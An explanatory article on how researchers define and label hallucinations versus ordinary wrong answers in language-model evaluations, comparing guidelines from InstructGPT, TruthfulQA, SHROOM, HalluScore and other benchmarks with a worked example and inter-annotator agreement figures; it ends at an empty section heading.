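# How evaluators tell hallucinations from wrong answers in instruction-following tests

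## What does it mean to label an answer as a hallucination?

To test how well a language model follows instructions, evaluators give it a prompt, which contains the instruction and any accompanying material, and collect the output. A labeler then reads the output and chooses from a fixed set of labels. The labeler can be a person or an automated labeler, which is a metric or a second model. The labels vary by test, but a typical form has a score for overall quality and several yes-or-no boxes, including whether the output fits the task, keeps to a stated constraint such as a word limit, and contains a hallucination.

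In ordinary usage, a hallucination is something the model made up. That definition is too loose for labelers, because a model that gives the wrong year has also, in a sense, made the year up. A published hallucination rate is the share of a stated set of outputs that labelers marked as hallucinations, so it depends on how they understood the word.

Researchers have not agreed on what the label means. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, searched fourteen databases, found 333 records that define the term for language models, and concluded that no consistent definition existed. Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025), in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, reviewed 64 human evaluations published between 2019 and 2024. They write that definitions in the field vary in what the labeler checks the output against, whether a claim must conflict with that material or can simply be unverified,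 and how many kinds of hallucination there are. Five of the papers gave no definition, and in eleven, the survey team could not tell what the labelers had checked the outputs against.

### Tasks, references and claims

The checks a labeler can make depend on the task. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) defines hallucination separately for closed-domain and open-domain tasks. In a closed-domain task, the model should use only information given in the input, as when a user supplies an article and asks for a summary. Hallucination then means making up extra information that was not in the given context. Anything in the summary that is absent from the article qualifies, even if it is true and however confidently the model states it. In an open-domain task, the model answers from its own knowledge, and hallucination means confidently giving false information about the world.

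The reference is the text or stored answer that a labeler checks an output against. It is normally the supplied material in a closed-domain task and often a stored answer of a few words in an open-domain test. A claim is one statement in an output that a labeler can judge separately. The core answer is the part of the output that answers the question. Added information is any claim that goes beyond both the core answer and the supplied material.

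A small example shows how these parts fit together. Ada Lovelace was an English mathematician who wrote a set of notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. Suppose a prompt contains the passage "Ada Lovelace published her notes on the Analytical Engine in 1843", and the user asks, from the passage only, when she published them. Seven models return seven outputs:

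- (a) "1843."
- (b) "1834."
- (c) "1843, and she was Lord Byron's daughter." (The addition is true, but it is not in the passage.)
- (d) "1843, in Paris." (The addition is false.)
- (e) "I'm not sure, perhaps 1834."
- (f) "In the nineteenth century."
- (g) A poem about engines.

The task is closed-domain and the passage is the reference. Output (d) contains two claims, a core answer about the year and added information about the place. Dividing an output into claims takes some judgment, even when the output is this short. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that an evaluator should not treat "X is true" and "X is likely true" as the same claim, which matters for output (e).

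### Support and truth

Calling a claim a "hallucination" can mean that the reference doesn't support it or that it is false. Most references are accurate, so unsupported claims are usually also false, but not always. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is given the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asked where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address. A researcher who works on summarization might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while one who works on open-domain questions might not, because it is true.

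They would require evaluators to state in advance which body of facts counts as true for the test, how much of it the model can see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. In the Holmes case, the reply is a hallucination if the passage overrides outside knowledge, but not if outside knowledge overrides the passage.

Support also has more than two possible outcomes. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, stress that a reference can fail to support a claim without contradicting it. An unsupported claim is any claim that the reference does not establish, whether or not it is true. A contradicted claim conflicts with the reference. Every contradicted claim is therefore unsupported, but many unsupported claims contradict nothing. Crossing the possible outcomes with truth gives six combinations:

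| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| **The passage supports it** | "1843", as in (a) | "1834", if a misprint in the passage gives that year |
| **The passage contradicts it** | "1843", if the passage has the same misprint | "1834", as in (b) |
| **The passage does neither** | "she was Lord Byron's daughter", as in (c) | "in Paris", as in (d) |

The faithfulness criterion counts any claim that the reference does not support as a hallucination, which covers the lower two rows of this table. The factual-correctness criterion counts only contradicted or false claims, which covers the middle row and the right-hand column. If the passage is accurate, the two criteria give different labels only for the cell that mentions Lord Byron's daughter, where the claim is true but unsupported.

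Summaries can contain statements that are true but not supported by the source. For *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), trained annotators checked one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles and marked any words that the article did not support. Each article had four summaries from models and one from the journalist who wrote it. For the best model, 73.1% of summaries had at least one unsupported passage, and 7.8% were unsupported yet true. Of the journalists' summaries, 76.9% contained something the article did not support. The researchers presumed that the journalists' summaries were accurate and did not check their truth. If those summaries were accurate, a test of support alone would reject about three quarters of them for including background that the writer knew.

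### Intrinsic and extrinsic, faithful and factual

Maynez and colleagues divided hallucinations by where the material came from. An intrinsic hallucination misuses information in the source document, and an extrinsic hallucination adds information that a reader could not infer from it. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) kept both terms in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* but defined them differently. They call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source, and extrinsic if the source can neither confirm nor refute it.

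These wordings usually give the same result, but they classify output (b) differently. The year 1834 contradicts the passage, so it is intrinsic under the later wording. Ji and colleagues use the same kind of error as their example, a summary that gives 2021 as the approval year of an Ebola vaccine when the source has 2019. But when one of the models in the BBC study turned the politician Zac Goldsmith into "Nigel Goldsmith", Maynez and colleagues classed "Nigel" as extrinsic because the article never introduced the name. By the same reasoning, 1834 would be extrinsic because it appears nowhere in the passage.

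*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for models that mostly work without a supplied source, uses the term in a third way. It defines an extrinsic hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data, and an intrinsic one as output that is inconsistent with the input. Neither definition depends on whether the output is true. For example, a model whose training data stopped in September 2023 might say that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. That answer has been false since the 2024 Paris games, but *HalluLens* does not count it as a hallucination because it matches the training data. A true answer can also be a hallucination if it contradicts the input. If a document in the prompt places the 2024 games on Mars, and the user asks where they took place according to the document, a model that answers "Paris" has hallucinated.

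The other pair of terms, faithfulness and factuality, corresponds closely to the questions of support and truth. Maynez and colleagues also drew this distinction. They considered a summary faithful if it stays within what the document supports, and factual if it is correct given world knowledge. They called information that is correct but absent from the document "factual hallucination". Ji and colleagues adopted this usage, and noted that some other researchers judge factuality against the source, which makes the two words mean the same thing. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still uses the distinction. It sorts hallucinations into a "factuality" type, which conflicts with world knowledge or which no real-world evidence can verify, and a "faithfulness" type. Under that scheme, an output can be labeled a hallucination for failing on either support or truth, and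 a reader has to look at the type to learn which.

### Plain errors and disputed labels

Output (a) is correct under any definition. Output (b) is an error, because it is false and the passage contradicts it. Whether it is also a hallucination depends on the labeler's rule. Under the guidelines of Valjakka and colleagues, an answer of "Lyon" to a question whose reference answer is "Paris" counts as a hallucination. A labeler who uses the word only for added information would mark (b) as wrong but not as a hallucination, because (b) gives a wrong core answer and adds nothing to it.

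Of the seven outputs, (d) is the closest to an agreed case of hallucination. Its core answer is right, but it adds a false claim, and both the faithfulness criterion and the factual-correctness criterion flag it. Output (c) also adds a claim to a correct answer, but the claim is true, so only the faithfulness criterion flags it. The user asked for an answer from the passage only, so (c) departs from the instruction whether or not a labeler calls it a hallucination.

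The year in output (e) is as wrong as the year in (b), but (e) is a hedged answer, meaning that it expresses doubt. The guidelines for *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a shared task in which teams compete to detect hallucinations, classify an incorrect response that expresses uncertainty as an error and reserve "hallucination" for unsupported or fabricated claims presented as fact. A labeler who looks only at the year has no reason to label (e) differently from (b). An abstention, such as "I don't know", is easier to label because it makes no claim about the year.

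Output (f) is true, and the passage supports it, since 1843 falls in the nineteenth century. But it is vaguer than the user wanted, and graders can reasonably disagree about whether to mark it wrong. Valjakka and colleagues tell their annotators that a vague answer is not a hallucination unless it contradicts the reference or contains a specific false detail.

Output (g) is an instruction breach, a failure to do what the user asked. Some researchers would also call it a hallucination. A 2023 taxonomy by Lei Huang and colleagues, as Bang and colleagues describe it, lists inconsistency with the instruction as one kind of faithfulness hallucination. Liu and colleagues class ignoring the goal as a separate kind of error. Labeling (g) as a hallucination is also difficult in practice, because a poem about engines may not contain any claim that a labeler could check against the passage.

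### Measuring agreement between labelers

With this many open cases, two labelers can read the same outputs and return different labels. The simplest measure of consistency is the share of outputs on which they agree, but part of that agreement would occur even if both labeled at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each labeler uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

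Suppose two labelers read the same 20 outputs. One flags 6 as hallucinations, and the other flags those 6 and 3 more. They agree on 17 of the 20 outputs (6 flagged and 11 clean), so their observed agreement, p_o, is 0.85. The first labeler flags 30% of outputs and the second 45%. If they distributed their flags at random, both would flag the same output 0.30 × 0.45 = 13.5% of the time, and both would pass it 0.70 × 0.55 = 38.5% of the time, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.52. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.69. Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025) use these numbers in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* for two obstetricians reading fetal heart traces. They find kappa easier to interpret through disagreement, so a value of 0.69 means that the pair disagreed 0.31 times as often as chance would predict.

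Correcting for chance agreement has a large effect when a label is rare. If two labelers each flag 5 outputs in 100 but never flag the same one, they still agree on 90 of the 100. They would be expected to agree on 90.5 by chance, so their kappa is slightly below zero. Raw agreement and kappa are closer when hallucinations are common. Two annotators working for Valjakka and colleagues gave the same label to 271 of 300 answers, an agreement of 90.3%, and their kappa was 0.808.

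A high kappa shows that two people applied a rule in the same way, not that the rule was right for the test. Two labelers would agree perfectly that output (c) is a hallucination if both followed the faithfulness criterion, and that it is not if both followed the factual-correctness criterion.

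## How did evaluators come to label added information as a separate failure?

In 2022, researchers at OpenAI made hallucination a separate item on the form they used to test InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that they had trained to follow written instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compared InstructGPT with GPT-3 on prompts that customers had sent to the company. Contractors rated the overall quality of each output from 1 to 7 and answered eleven yes-or-no questions about it.

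One of the eleven boxes was labeled "Hallucination". Two more dealt with the instruction. The first was "Fails to follow the correct instruction / task", and the second recorded whether the output satisfied any constraint the user had set, such as "Write your answer in 2 paragraphs or less." The other eight covered topics such as violent content, harmful advice and expressions of opinion.

With separate boxes, labelers can mark an output as failing in one way and passing in the others. Suppose a user asks for a summary of an article in two paragraphs or fewer. A four-paragraph summary that uses only information from the article breaks the length constraint but contains no hallucination. If a summary is two paragraphs long but includes an invented quotation, the hallucination is its only failure. A labeler might give both summaries the same low quality score, which alone would not show how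 each one failed.

Ouyang and colleagues chose narrow questions partly because broad ones had not worked. Earlier in the project, they had asked labelers whether an output was "potentially harmful", but they dropped the question because labelers had to speculate too much about how people would use the output. Honesty was also hard to judge, because an evaluator would have to compare a model's output with its beliefs, which the researchers had no way to infer. They instead measured truthfulness, meaning whether the model's statements are true. Labelers used the hallucination box to mark made-up information on closed-domain tasks, and a separate set of questions tested for false statements about the world.

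### Why the box covered only closed-domain tasks

Summarization researchers, such as Maynez and colleagues, were already checking outputs against their sources. Ouyang and colleagues applied the same idea to every closed-domain task. On those tasks, GPT-3 made up information in 41% of outputs and InstructGPT in 21%. The main results combine models of three sizes, from 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters, because there were few labeled outputs.

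The rule makes little sense for other tasks. One sample instruction in the study is "Write a story about a wise frog." A labeler who flagged everything absent from the prompt would have to flag the whole story. A factual question such as "Who built the Statue of Liberty?" has the same problem, because any correct answer names someone the prompt does not mention.

Closed-domain tasks were a small minority of what OpenAI's customers asked for. An appendix to the paper marks only 11.8% of the test prompts as closed domain, which would be about 377 of the 3,196 prompts if labelers had classified every one. Among the prompts used in training, summarization, questions about a supplied text, and extraction of details from a text together made up 8.7%, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 56.8%. The rates of 41% and 21% are therefore the share of closed-domain outputs that contained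 something invented, not the share of all outputs.

As a result, the hallucination label did not cover many false statements. Ouyang and colleagues published an example in which a user asks what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. In GPT-3's answer, the pumpkin pulls the cannonball in because pumpkins are strong magnets. Most people would call that a hallucination, but the closed-domain rule did not apply because the user supplied no source. Labelers could still mark the answer down for quality, since their instructions treated clearly false information about the world as a failure of truthfulness.

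### How TruthfulQA covered false statements

The OpenAI team measured false statements about the world with *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test by Lin, Hilton and Evans. It has 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories, which the three researchers wrote so that some people would answer falsely because of a common misconception. For example, when asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis. The model receives no passage to work from. Evaluators judge its reply using the true answers, false answers and source supplied with each question.

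Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment", "I don't know" and true but irrelevant statements all pass. A model that replied "No comment" to all 817 questions would get a perfect score for truthfulness, so the researchers rated separately whether each answer was informative. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, but only 21% of its answers were both true and informative. A person who took the test with internet access scored 94% and 87% on the same two measures.

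InstructGPT gave true and informative answers somewhat more often than GPT-3, except at the smallest size, where it did slightly worse. When the prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain, the InstructGPT models tended to give truthful but uninformative answers. The informativeness rating matters because a model can make few false statements by rarely giving a definite answer.

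TruthfulQA and the hallucination box measure different things. A true statement that is missing from the supplied article would pass TruthfulQA but fail on the hallucination box. Neither measure counts a false claim in an ordinary open-domain request, such as the one about the pumpkin. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their two measures captured only a small part of what truthfulness means. Their evaluation used "hallucination" only for the closed-domain failure, but OpenAI's report on GPT-4 a year later also used the word for false statements about the world.

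### Hallucination in lists of errors

A year before the InstructGPT paper, *GooAQ* (2021) had already listed hallucination beside other errors in an open-domain test. The work introduced a dataset of about three million questions and answers collected from Google. The researchers trained a small and a large version of the language model T5 to answer the questions without looking anything up. One of them then read 30 answers from each model and marked four kinds of error, which the team had adapted from evaluations of text summaries:

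- incompleteness, where the answer lacks expected substance
- redundancy, where it repeats itself
- hallucination, where it contains made-up statements
- incoherence, where it has grammatical errors

The small model's answers were incomplete in 52.5% of cases, redundant in 65% and hallucinated in 47.5%. The large model's answers were incomplete in 22.5% of cases, redundant in 8.3% and hallucinated in 18.3%. An answer could have more than one error, so the small model's percentages add up to 165%.

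Two published examples show how much the label depended on the researcher's judgment. One question asked how much it costs to get married in court. Google's answer mentioned a $69 payment, while the model gave $40,000 to $50,000 and repeated the figure twice. The researcher marked this as both a hallucination and redundant, explaining that the model had made up numbers that did not seem reasonable. Another question asked who went to the Super Bowl last year, and the model described a game between the New York Giants and the New York Giants. The researcher marked that answer as redundant only. It is false, since a team cannot play itself, but the list had no category for false answers, and the researcher did not treat this one as made up. With one labeler and so few answers, the hallucination rates are rough estimates at best.

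Lewis, White and colleagues (2025), in *Winning Big with Small Models*, used a longer list for a closed-domain test. They gave seven models questions about a Samsung television, each with a passage from the user manual. Three doctoral students in linguistics then labeled 100 answers from each model. The main error categories were:

- hallucination, where the answer contains information that is not in the manual
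- non-answer, where it does not answer the question
- partial answer, where it leaves out part of the answer or something important
- bad "I don't know", where the model abstains although the passage has the answer

The students could also mark an answer as disfluent or as having some other error. An "I don't know" counted as good if the passage did not contain the answer.

The training slides for the students include an example that separates several of these categories. A user asks whether a television has an antenna output and whether it has the VESA hole pattern, a standard arrangement of screw holes for wall mounting. The passage covers only the antenna. A reply that says yes to both questions is labeled a hallucination. The label fits its name here, because the model added a made-up claim about the holes to a correct answer about the antenna. A reply that answers only the antenna question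 is a partial answer. A reply that answers the antenna question and explains that the passage does not mention VESA gets the good "I don't know" label.

In another example on the slides, a user asks why the television smells of plastic, and the passage explains that the smell is normal and will fade. One reply tells the user to contact customer service. Lewis and colleagues label this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage. The whole reply is wrong, rather than a correct answer with added information, but the list has no separate category for wrong answers.

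The seven models made 147 errors in 700 answers, and 71 of these were hallucinations. There were 23 partial answers, 3 bad "I don't know" replies and 2 non-answers. The 71 hallucinations include both contradictions and additions, and the published totals do not separate them. Each answer also received only one final label, decided by majority vote, whereas the InstructGPT form allowed several flags per output. If all three students chose different labels, the answer received the most severe one, and hallucination ranked as the most severe. This happened for only about 3 of the 700 answers, so the ranking had little effect on the totals.

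The wording of the definition also varied slightly. The category list defines a hallucination as information that is not in the manual, while the students' slides define it as information that does not come from the provided passage. A correct statement from another page of the manual would be a hallucination under the slides' definition but not under the list's.

### Saying less and saying something else

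The most explicit attempt to define hallucination as adding unsupported information comes from SHROOM, a 2024 competition to build automatic hallucination detectors. Mickus, Zosa and colleagues (2024), in *SemEval-2024 Task 6*, collected 4,000 outputs from models that translated sentences, paraphrased them or wrote dictionary definitions. Annotators compared each output with a reference, an example of what the model should ideally have produced. They answered one yes-or-no question, whether the output contained only information that the reference supported, and a "no" meant the output was a hallucination.

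A labeler checks whether the output follows from the reference, meaning that anyone who accepted the reference would also have to accept the output. The two can use different words, so "My tie is blue" passes if the reference is "my tie is the color of the sky".

An output that says less than the reference, which the guidelines call undergeneration, also doesn't count as a hallucination. For example, if the reference is "I can't do it alone. You have to help me." and a model produces only "I can't do it alone," the output leaves out half of the message, but everything it does say is supported. It may still be a poor translation or paraphrase.

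The guidelines summarize the rule by calling a hallucination an output that is "more specific than it should be", but their first example does not fit this description. The reference is "The worship of trees", and the model's definition is "The study of trees". All five organizers who tried out the task considered this a hallucination, although the model only replaced "worship" with "study", which is not a more specific form of worship.

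Whether the output follows from the reference is only half of the relationship between them. The reference may or may not follow from the output as well, which gives four cases:

| Does the output follow from the reference? | Does the reference follow from the output? | Example | SHROOM label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | "Capable of being parachuted" for "Capable of being deployed by parachute" | Not a hallucination |
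| Yes | No | "I can't do it alone" for the two-sentence message | Not a hallucination (undergeneration) |
| No | Yes | "1843, in Paris" for "1843" | Hallucination |
| No | No | "The study of trees" for "The worship of trees" | Hallucination |

Only the third row describes an output that is more specific than the reference. The fourth contains substitutions, where the output replaces information in the reference instead of adding to it. A support test uses only the first column, so it gives both rows the same label.

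Mickus and colleagues treat them alike because, they argue, an output that does not follow from the reference must contain some information that the reference lacks. In the example about trees, that information is the word "study". This position is consistent, but the year "1834" is also information that the Lovelace passage lacks. If replacing the right word with a wrong one counts as adding information, then every wrong answer adds information. The test can therefore separate unsupported statements from omissions, but not inventions from ordinary errors.

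Annotators are more likely to label a misunderstanding as added information when they check the output against a text the model hasn't seen. In a summarization task, the model has read the source that labelers use to check it. In SHROOM's definition task, the model saw an example of a word in use and had to define it, and annotators compared its answer with a dictionary definition it had never seen. If the model misunderstands the word, the dictionary definition won't support its answer, even if the model was not elaborating on what it was given. The label then works much like a mark for a wrong answer, except that incomplete answers pass.

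The organizers were also not fully strict in applying the inference test, and evidently allowed small additions. They agreed that "When was the last time you saw him?" was an acceptable output for "When did you see him?", although "last time" suggests more than one meeting.

In the two parts of SHROOM's test set, a majority of annotators marked about 41% and 37% of the outputs as hallucinations. These figures are a poor guide to how often the models would hallucinate in normal use, because the organizers selected fluent outputs of varying quality. The labels also do not distinguish added information from substituted information, so they cannot be used to measure how common each was.

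### Applying the guidelines to the Lovelace outputs

The four sets of guidelines can be compared on three of the outputs from the Lovelace example, where the passage gives 1843 as the year of publication:

| Guidelines | (b) "1834." | (d) "1843, in Paris." | (f) "In the nineteenth century." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | Probably a hallucination | Hallucination | No hallucination, but perhaps a lower quality score |
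| *GooAQ* | Unclear | Hallucination | Incompleteness |
| Lewis and colleagues | Hallucination | Hallucination | Partial answer |
| Mickus and colleagues | Hallucination | Hallucination | Not a hallucination (undergeneration) |

Output (d) is a hallucination under all four guidelines, because the model added a made-up place of publication to a correct answer. Output (f) is not a hallucination under any of them, because it only leaves out some of what is in the passage. The guidelines differ only in whether they have a name for this kind of omission.

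Output (b) is harder to place, since none of the four forms has a box for an answer that is simply wrong. It contradicts the passage, as the advice to contact customer service did, so Lewis and colleagues would call it a hallucination. For Mickus and colleagues it is a substitution, like "study" for "worship". On the InstructGPT form, a labeler who read the rule literally would also call it a hallucination, because the year 1834 does not appear in the input. Another labeler might decide that the model had misread a detail, not made one up. That labeler could only give it a low score for quality, because the box for failing to follow the task would not fit a model that did try to answer the question. In *GooAQ*, the invented price of a wedding suggests that a wrong number can be a hallucination, while the Super Bowl answer suggests that a false statement need not be one.

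## When is a wrong answer not a hallucination?

Alansari and Luqman (2026), in *HalluScore*, give an explicit rule for flatly wrong answers such as "1834". They define a hallucination as "the generation of an unsupported real-world fact" and an error as any other incorrect output. They also write that every hallucination is an error, so "plain error" here means an incorrect output that is not a hallucination.

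HalluScore is an open-domain test of 827 Arabic questions, each with a stored answer. Its definition of hallucination refers to unsupported facts, but most classifications depend on how confidently the model answers. As under the *Halluscoring 2026* guidelines, a wrong answer counts as a hallucination unless it expresses doubt, in which case it counts as a plain error.

### Eight rules for annotators

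Annotators compared each answer with the stored one and followed eight rules:

| What the answer does | Label |
|---|---|
| Contradicts verified factual sources | Factual hallucination |
| Misinterprets the question | Faithfulness hallucination |
| Gives a made-up fact in reply to an ambiguous, unknown or unanswerable question | Factual hallucination |
| Uses a phrase such as "many think" or "many people believe" | Factual hallucination |
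| States "I don't know" or that the question has no answer | No hallucination |
| Answers cautiously | No hallucination |
| Contains the correct answer in clumsy language | No hallucination |
| Avoids hallucination in its main answer but includes some inaccurate information | No hallucination, but the annotator records the inaccurate words |

The rule on contradiction counts ordinary mistakes of fact as hallucinations. One question asks what year the schistosomiasis worm was discovered, and the stored answer is 1851. A model that replies only "1861" has hallucinated. By the same rule, so has a model that replies "1834" to the question about Lovelace's notes.

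The rule on misinterpretation uses "faithfulness" in an unusual way. HalluScore supplies no source, so the model can only be unfaithful to the question.

Invented answers are easiest to identify when the question is unanswerable. For example, one question asks what year the singer Mohammed Abdu performed with Umm Kulthum. They never performed together, so a model that names a year has made up a concert.

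The rule about "many people believe" is harder to reconcile with the definition. Several questions test common myths, including whether cracking your fingers can give you arthritis. "Many people believe that it does" is a true statement about people, yet annotators must mark it as a factual hallucination, probably because it repeats the myth without rejecting it. But "Perhaps it does" also repeats the myth, and an annotator could excuse that as a cautious answer.

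The final rule has the oddest result. Output (d), "1843, in Paris", is the closest to an agreed case of hallucination, but under these rules its main label is "no hallucination", and the annotator only notes the words "in Paris". Output (b), which gives only the wrong year, counts as a full hallucination.

*Halluscoring 2026* combined these questions with a second Arabic dataset, HalluTruthQA, whose annotators followed the opposite rule. They marked the whole answer as hallucinated if any date, quotation or other detail was wrong, even if the main conclusion was right. Teams that trained detectors on the combined data were therefore using a "hallucination" label with two meanings. An answer like (d) would be labeled a hallucination in one dataset but not in the other.

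### Results on questions chosen for difficulty

Alansari and Luqman collected 1,500 questions through crowdsourcing and by translating part of TruthfulQA. They removed 347 that were unclear, duplicated or otherwise unsuitable. They tested 17 models on the remaining 1,153 and kept only the 327 questions on which at least three models hallucinated. They then added 500 new questions aimed at the weaknesses they had seen, such as false premises and obscure facts.

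The rates are therefore much higher than they would be on ordinary questions. They also describe models from 2025 or earlier. These are the results for six of the 17:

| Model | Average answer length (words) | Factual hallucination | Faithfulness hallucination | "Prt.%" column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.90 | 25.15% | 0.73% | 0.01 |
| Claude Opus | 24.55 | 33.01% | 0.85% | 0.03 |
| GPT-o4-mini | 8.69 | 46.43% | 1.33% | 0.02 |
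| Grok 4 | 13.85 | 65.42% | 0.97% | 0.04 |
| GPT-o3 | 5.20 | 80.05% | 3.51% | 0.00 |
| Noon | 12.22 | 85.01% | 13.30% | 0.01 |

GPT-5 had the lowest rate of factual hallucination and Noon, a small Arabic model, the highest. GPT-o3's rate was surprisingly high, 34 points above that of the related GPT-o4-mini. The prompt may have contributed, because it told every model to answer briefly and without additional details. GPT-o3's answers averaged about five words, which left little room to express doubt, and a wrong answer that expresses doubt counts as an error rather than a hallucination. But brevity can't fully explain the high rate, because GPT-5 also gave short answers.

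The table has no column for plain errors. Annotators recorded each answer as hallucinated or not, so they grouped hedged wrong answers with correct ones. About 74% of GPT-5's answers were not hallucinations of either kind, factual or faithfulness, but the table does not show how many of those answers were right.

The last column, for partial hallucinations, is almost certainly mislabeled. It covers answers that avoided hallucination on the main point but included false details. Its heading and the accompanying text give the values as percentages, but one answer out of 827 is 0.12%, so a model could not have a rate of 0.01% or 0.04%. The values make sense as proportions, in which case Grok 4's 0.04 means 4%, or about 33 answers.

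Even then, the column understates how often some models embellished. Only an answer without a main hallucination can count as a partial hallucination. Grok 4 had roughly 280 such answers, so its 33 partial hallucinations would be about 12% of them. The same calculation gives between 4% and 5% for Claude Opus. Alansari and Luqman connect partial hallucination with longer answers, but Claude Opus had the lower adjusted rate even though it wrote longer answers than Grok 4.

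### Which confident mistakes are plain errors?

A confident wrong answer to a factual question always asserts something the evidence does not support. The definition therefore makes it a hallucination, whether the model invented the answer, misremembered it or confused two similar names. The remaining plain errors are mostly hedged answers, along with abstentions if those count as incorrect. *Halluscoring 2026* reports nearly perfect agreement between the annotators, which is easier to reach when almost every confident wrong answer gets the same label.

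Other tasks, such as arithmetic, should be a better test because a model can get them wrong without claiming anything new about the world. One of HalluScore's 37 calculation questions asks for three consecutive integers that add up to 96. The answer is 31, 32 and 33. If a model replied "30, 31 and 32", which add up to 93, most people would call it a slip, and it would be a stretch to call it an unsupported real-world fact. But Alansari and Luqman report factual hallucination rates for calculation questions, so in practice their annotators counted wrong sums as hallucinations. They take the Arabic models' high rates as a sign of weak numerical reasoning.

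Classification raises a similar problem. In another question, the model must say whether "book" is the subject or the predicate of the Arabic sentence for "I have a book". A model that picks the wrong one has misanalyzed the sentence, but it hasn't made anything up, because the user supplied both options. Its answer still counts as a hallucination under the rule on contradiction. So would labeling a favorable film review "negative", if the annotator treats the correct label as a fact.

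In an extraction task, every word of a wrong answer can come from the source. Suppose a passage reads "Babbage was born in 1791 and Lovelace in 1815", and the user asks for Lovelace's year of birth. A model that answers "1791" has copied a date from the passage but attached it to the wrong person. HalluScore has no tasks with a supplied passage, so its rules do not directly settle this case. Under a literal reading of the definition, the answer is a hallucination, because "Lovelace was born in 1791" is an unsupported claim about the world.

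*Halluscoring 2026* includes a question about the year the poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University. The reference answer is that he graduated from the University of Damascus in 1945. The model Allam replied "In the year 1945", and the published label is "hallucinated". The year is correct for his Damascus degree, but the answer is wrong because it leaves the false premise about Cairo uncorrected. An annotator can see this only by reading the answer together with the question.

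Some researchers do separate such mistakes from hallucinations. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) gives spelling errors, syntax errors, wrong logic and incorrect answers as examples of mistakes, and invented facts, made-up functions and unsupported claims as examples of hallucinations. A program that stops counting one step too early would therefore contain a mistake, while one that calls a function that does not exist would contain a hallucination. This distinction fits the arithmetic and classification cases well but helps less with "1834", because the review lists failures of factual recall under mistakes and also defines a hallucination as fluent, factually incorrect output without support.

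### Wrong but vague

Valjakka and colleagues distinguish hallucinations from other wrong answers by how specific they are. They exempt vague answers in both their instructions to annotators and their prompts for automated labelers, where they write, "Wrong-but-vague is NOT a hallucination." Such an answer counts as incorrect instead, with the same exceptions in both cases for contradictions and specific false details.

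The exemption is narrower than its name suggests. If a model says that Lovelace published her notes "before Queen Victoria's reign", the answer is vague but still counts as a hallucination, because Victoria came to the throne in 1837 and the reference year is 1843. "A long time ago" is exempt because it is not false. The exemption mainly covers answers that fail to give the requested information, so "wrong" here means something closer to "inadequate".

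The prompts also set out the order in which the labeler should ask its questions:

1. Does the answer match the reference? If so, label it a hallucination only if it adds a contradicted or false detail.
2. If it does not match, does the core answer conflict with the reference? If so, it is a hallucination.
3. If there is no conflict, is the answer a refusal or an expression of uncertainty? If so, it is not a hallucination.
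4. Otherwise, does it include a specific false detail? If so, it is a hallucination.

The order of these steps affects the label for output (e), "I'm not sure, perhaps 1834." A labeler that follows them literally will find that 1834 conflicts with 1843 and call the output a hallucination before reaching the question about uncertainty. Under the rules of Alansari and Luqman, it is a plain error. The boundary case that Valjakka and colleagues publish for human annotators, a bare "I am not sure", does not resolve the disagreement because it contains no guess.

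Arithmetic slips, wrong classifications and wrong extractions are also hallucinations under these steps if the core answer conflicts with the reference. Confidence affects the label mainly in a longer version of the prompt, where any confident, specific answer is a hallucination if the reference is something like "Unknown".

### Hallucination as confident error

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue that the official definition of a hallucination should be a confident incorrect response. They put expressed uncertainty in a separate category. Many earlier definitions require a hallucination to be plausible, but Kim and colleagues point out that almost every output would meet that requirement because current models are fluent by default. They also argue that confident errors are more dangerous because nothing warns the reader to check them.

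*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) takes a similar view, describing hallucinations as "overconfident, plausible falsehoods" and as a special case of error. Other researchers use much broader definitions. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) defines a set of standard answers to each question and counts any response outside that set as a hallucination. Under this formal definition, every wrong answer is a hallucination, and so is a correct answer worded differently from every answer in the set. The survey acknowledges this and notes that judging whether two answers mean the same thing requires more sophisticated methods.

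To find out which view was most common, Kim and colleagues examined 91 papers on text models with "hallucination" in the title, published at five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. They sorted the definitions into four groups:

| Definition of hallucination | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any factual error, however confident | 36 | 40% |
| Confident or plausible factual error | 32 | 35% |
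| Output unfaithful to a supplied source | 19 | 21% |
| Output that contradicts itself | 4 | 4% |

They also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers. All but one thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four reported doing so in their own work. The sample is small, and respondents could agree that the two differ without agreeing that confidence defines one of them. Still, the answers suggest that researchers often fail to measure a difference they consider important.

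### Asking the same question in other words

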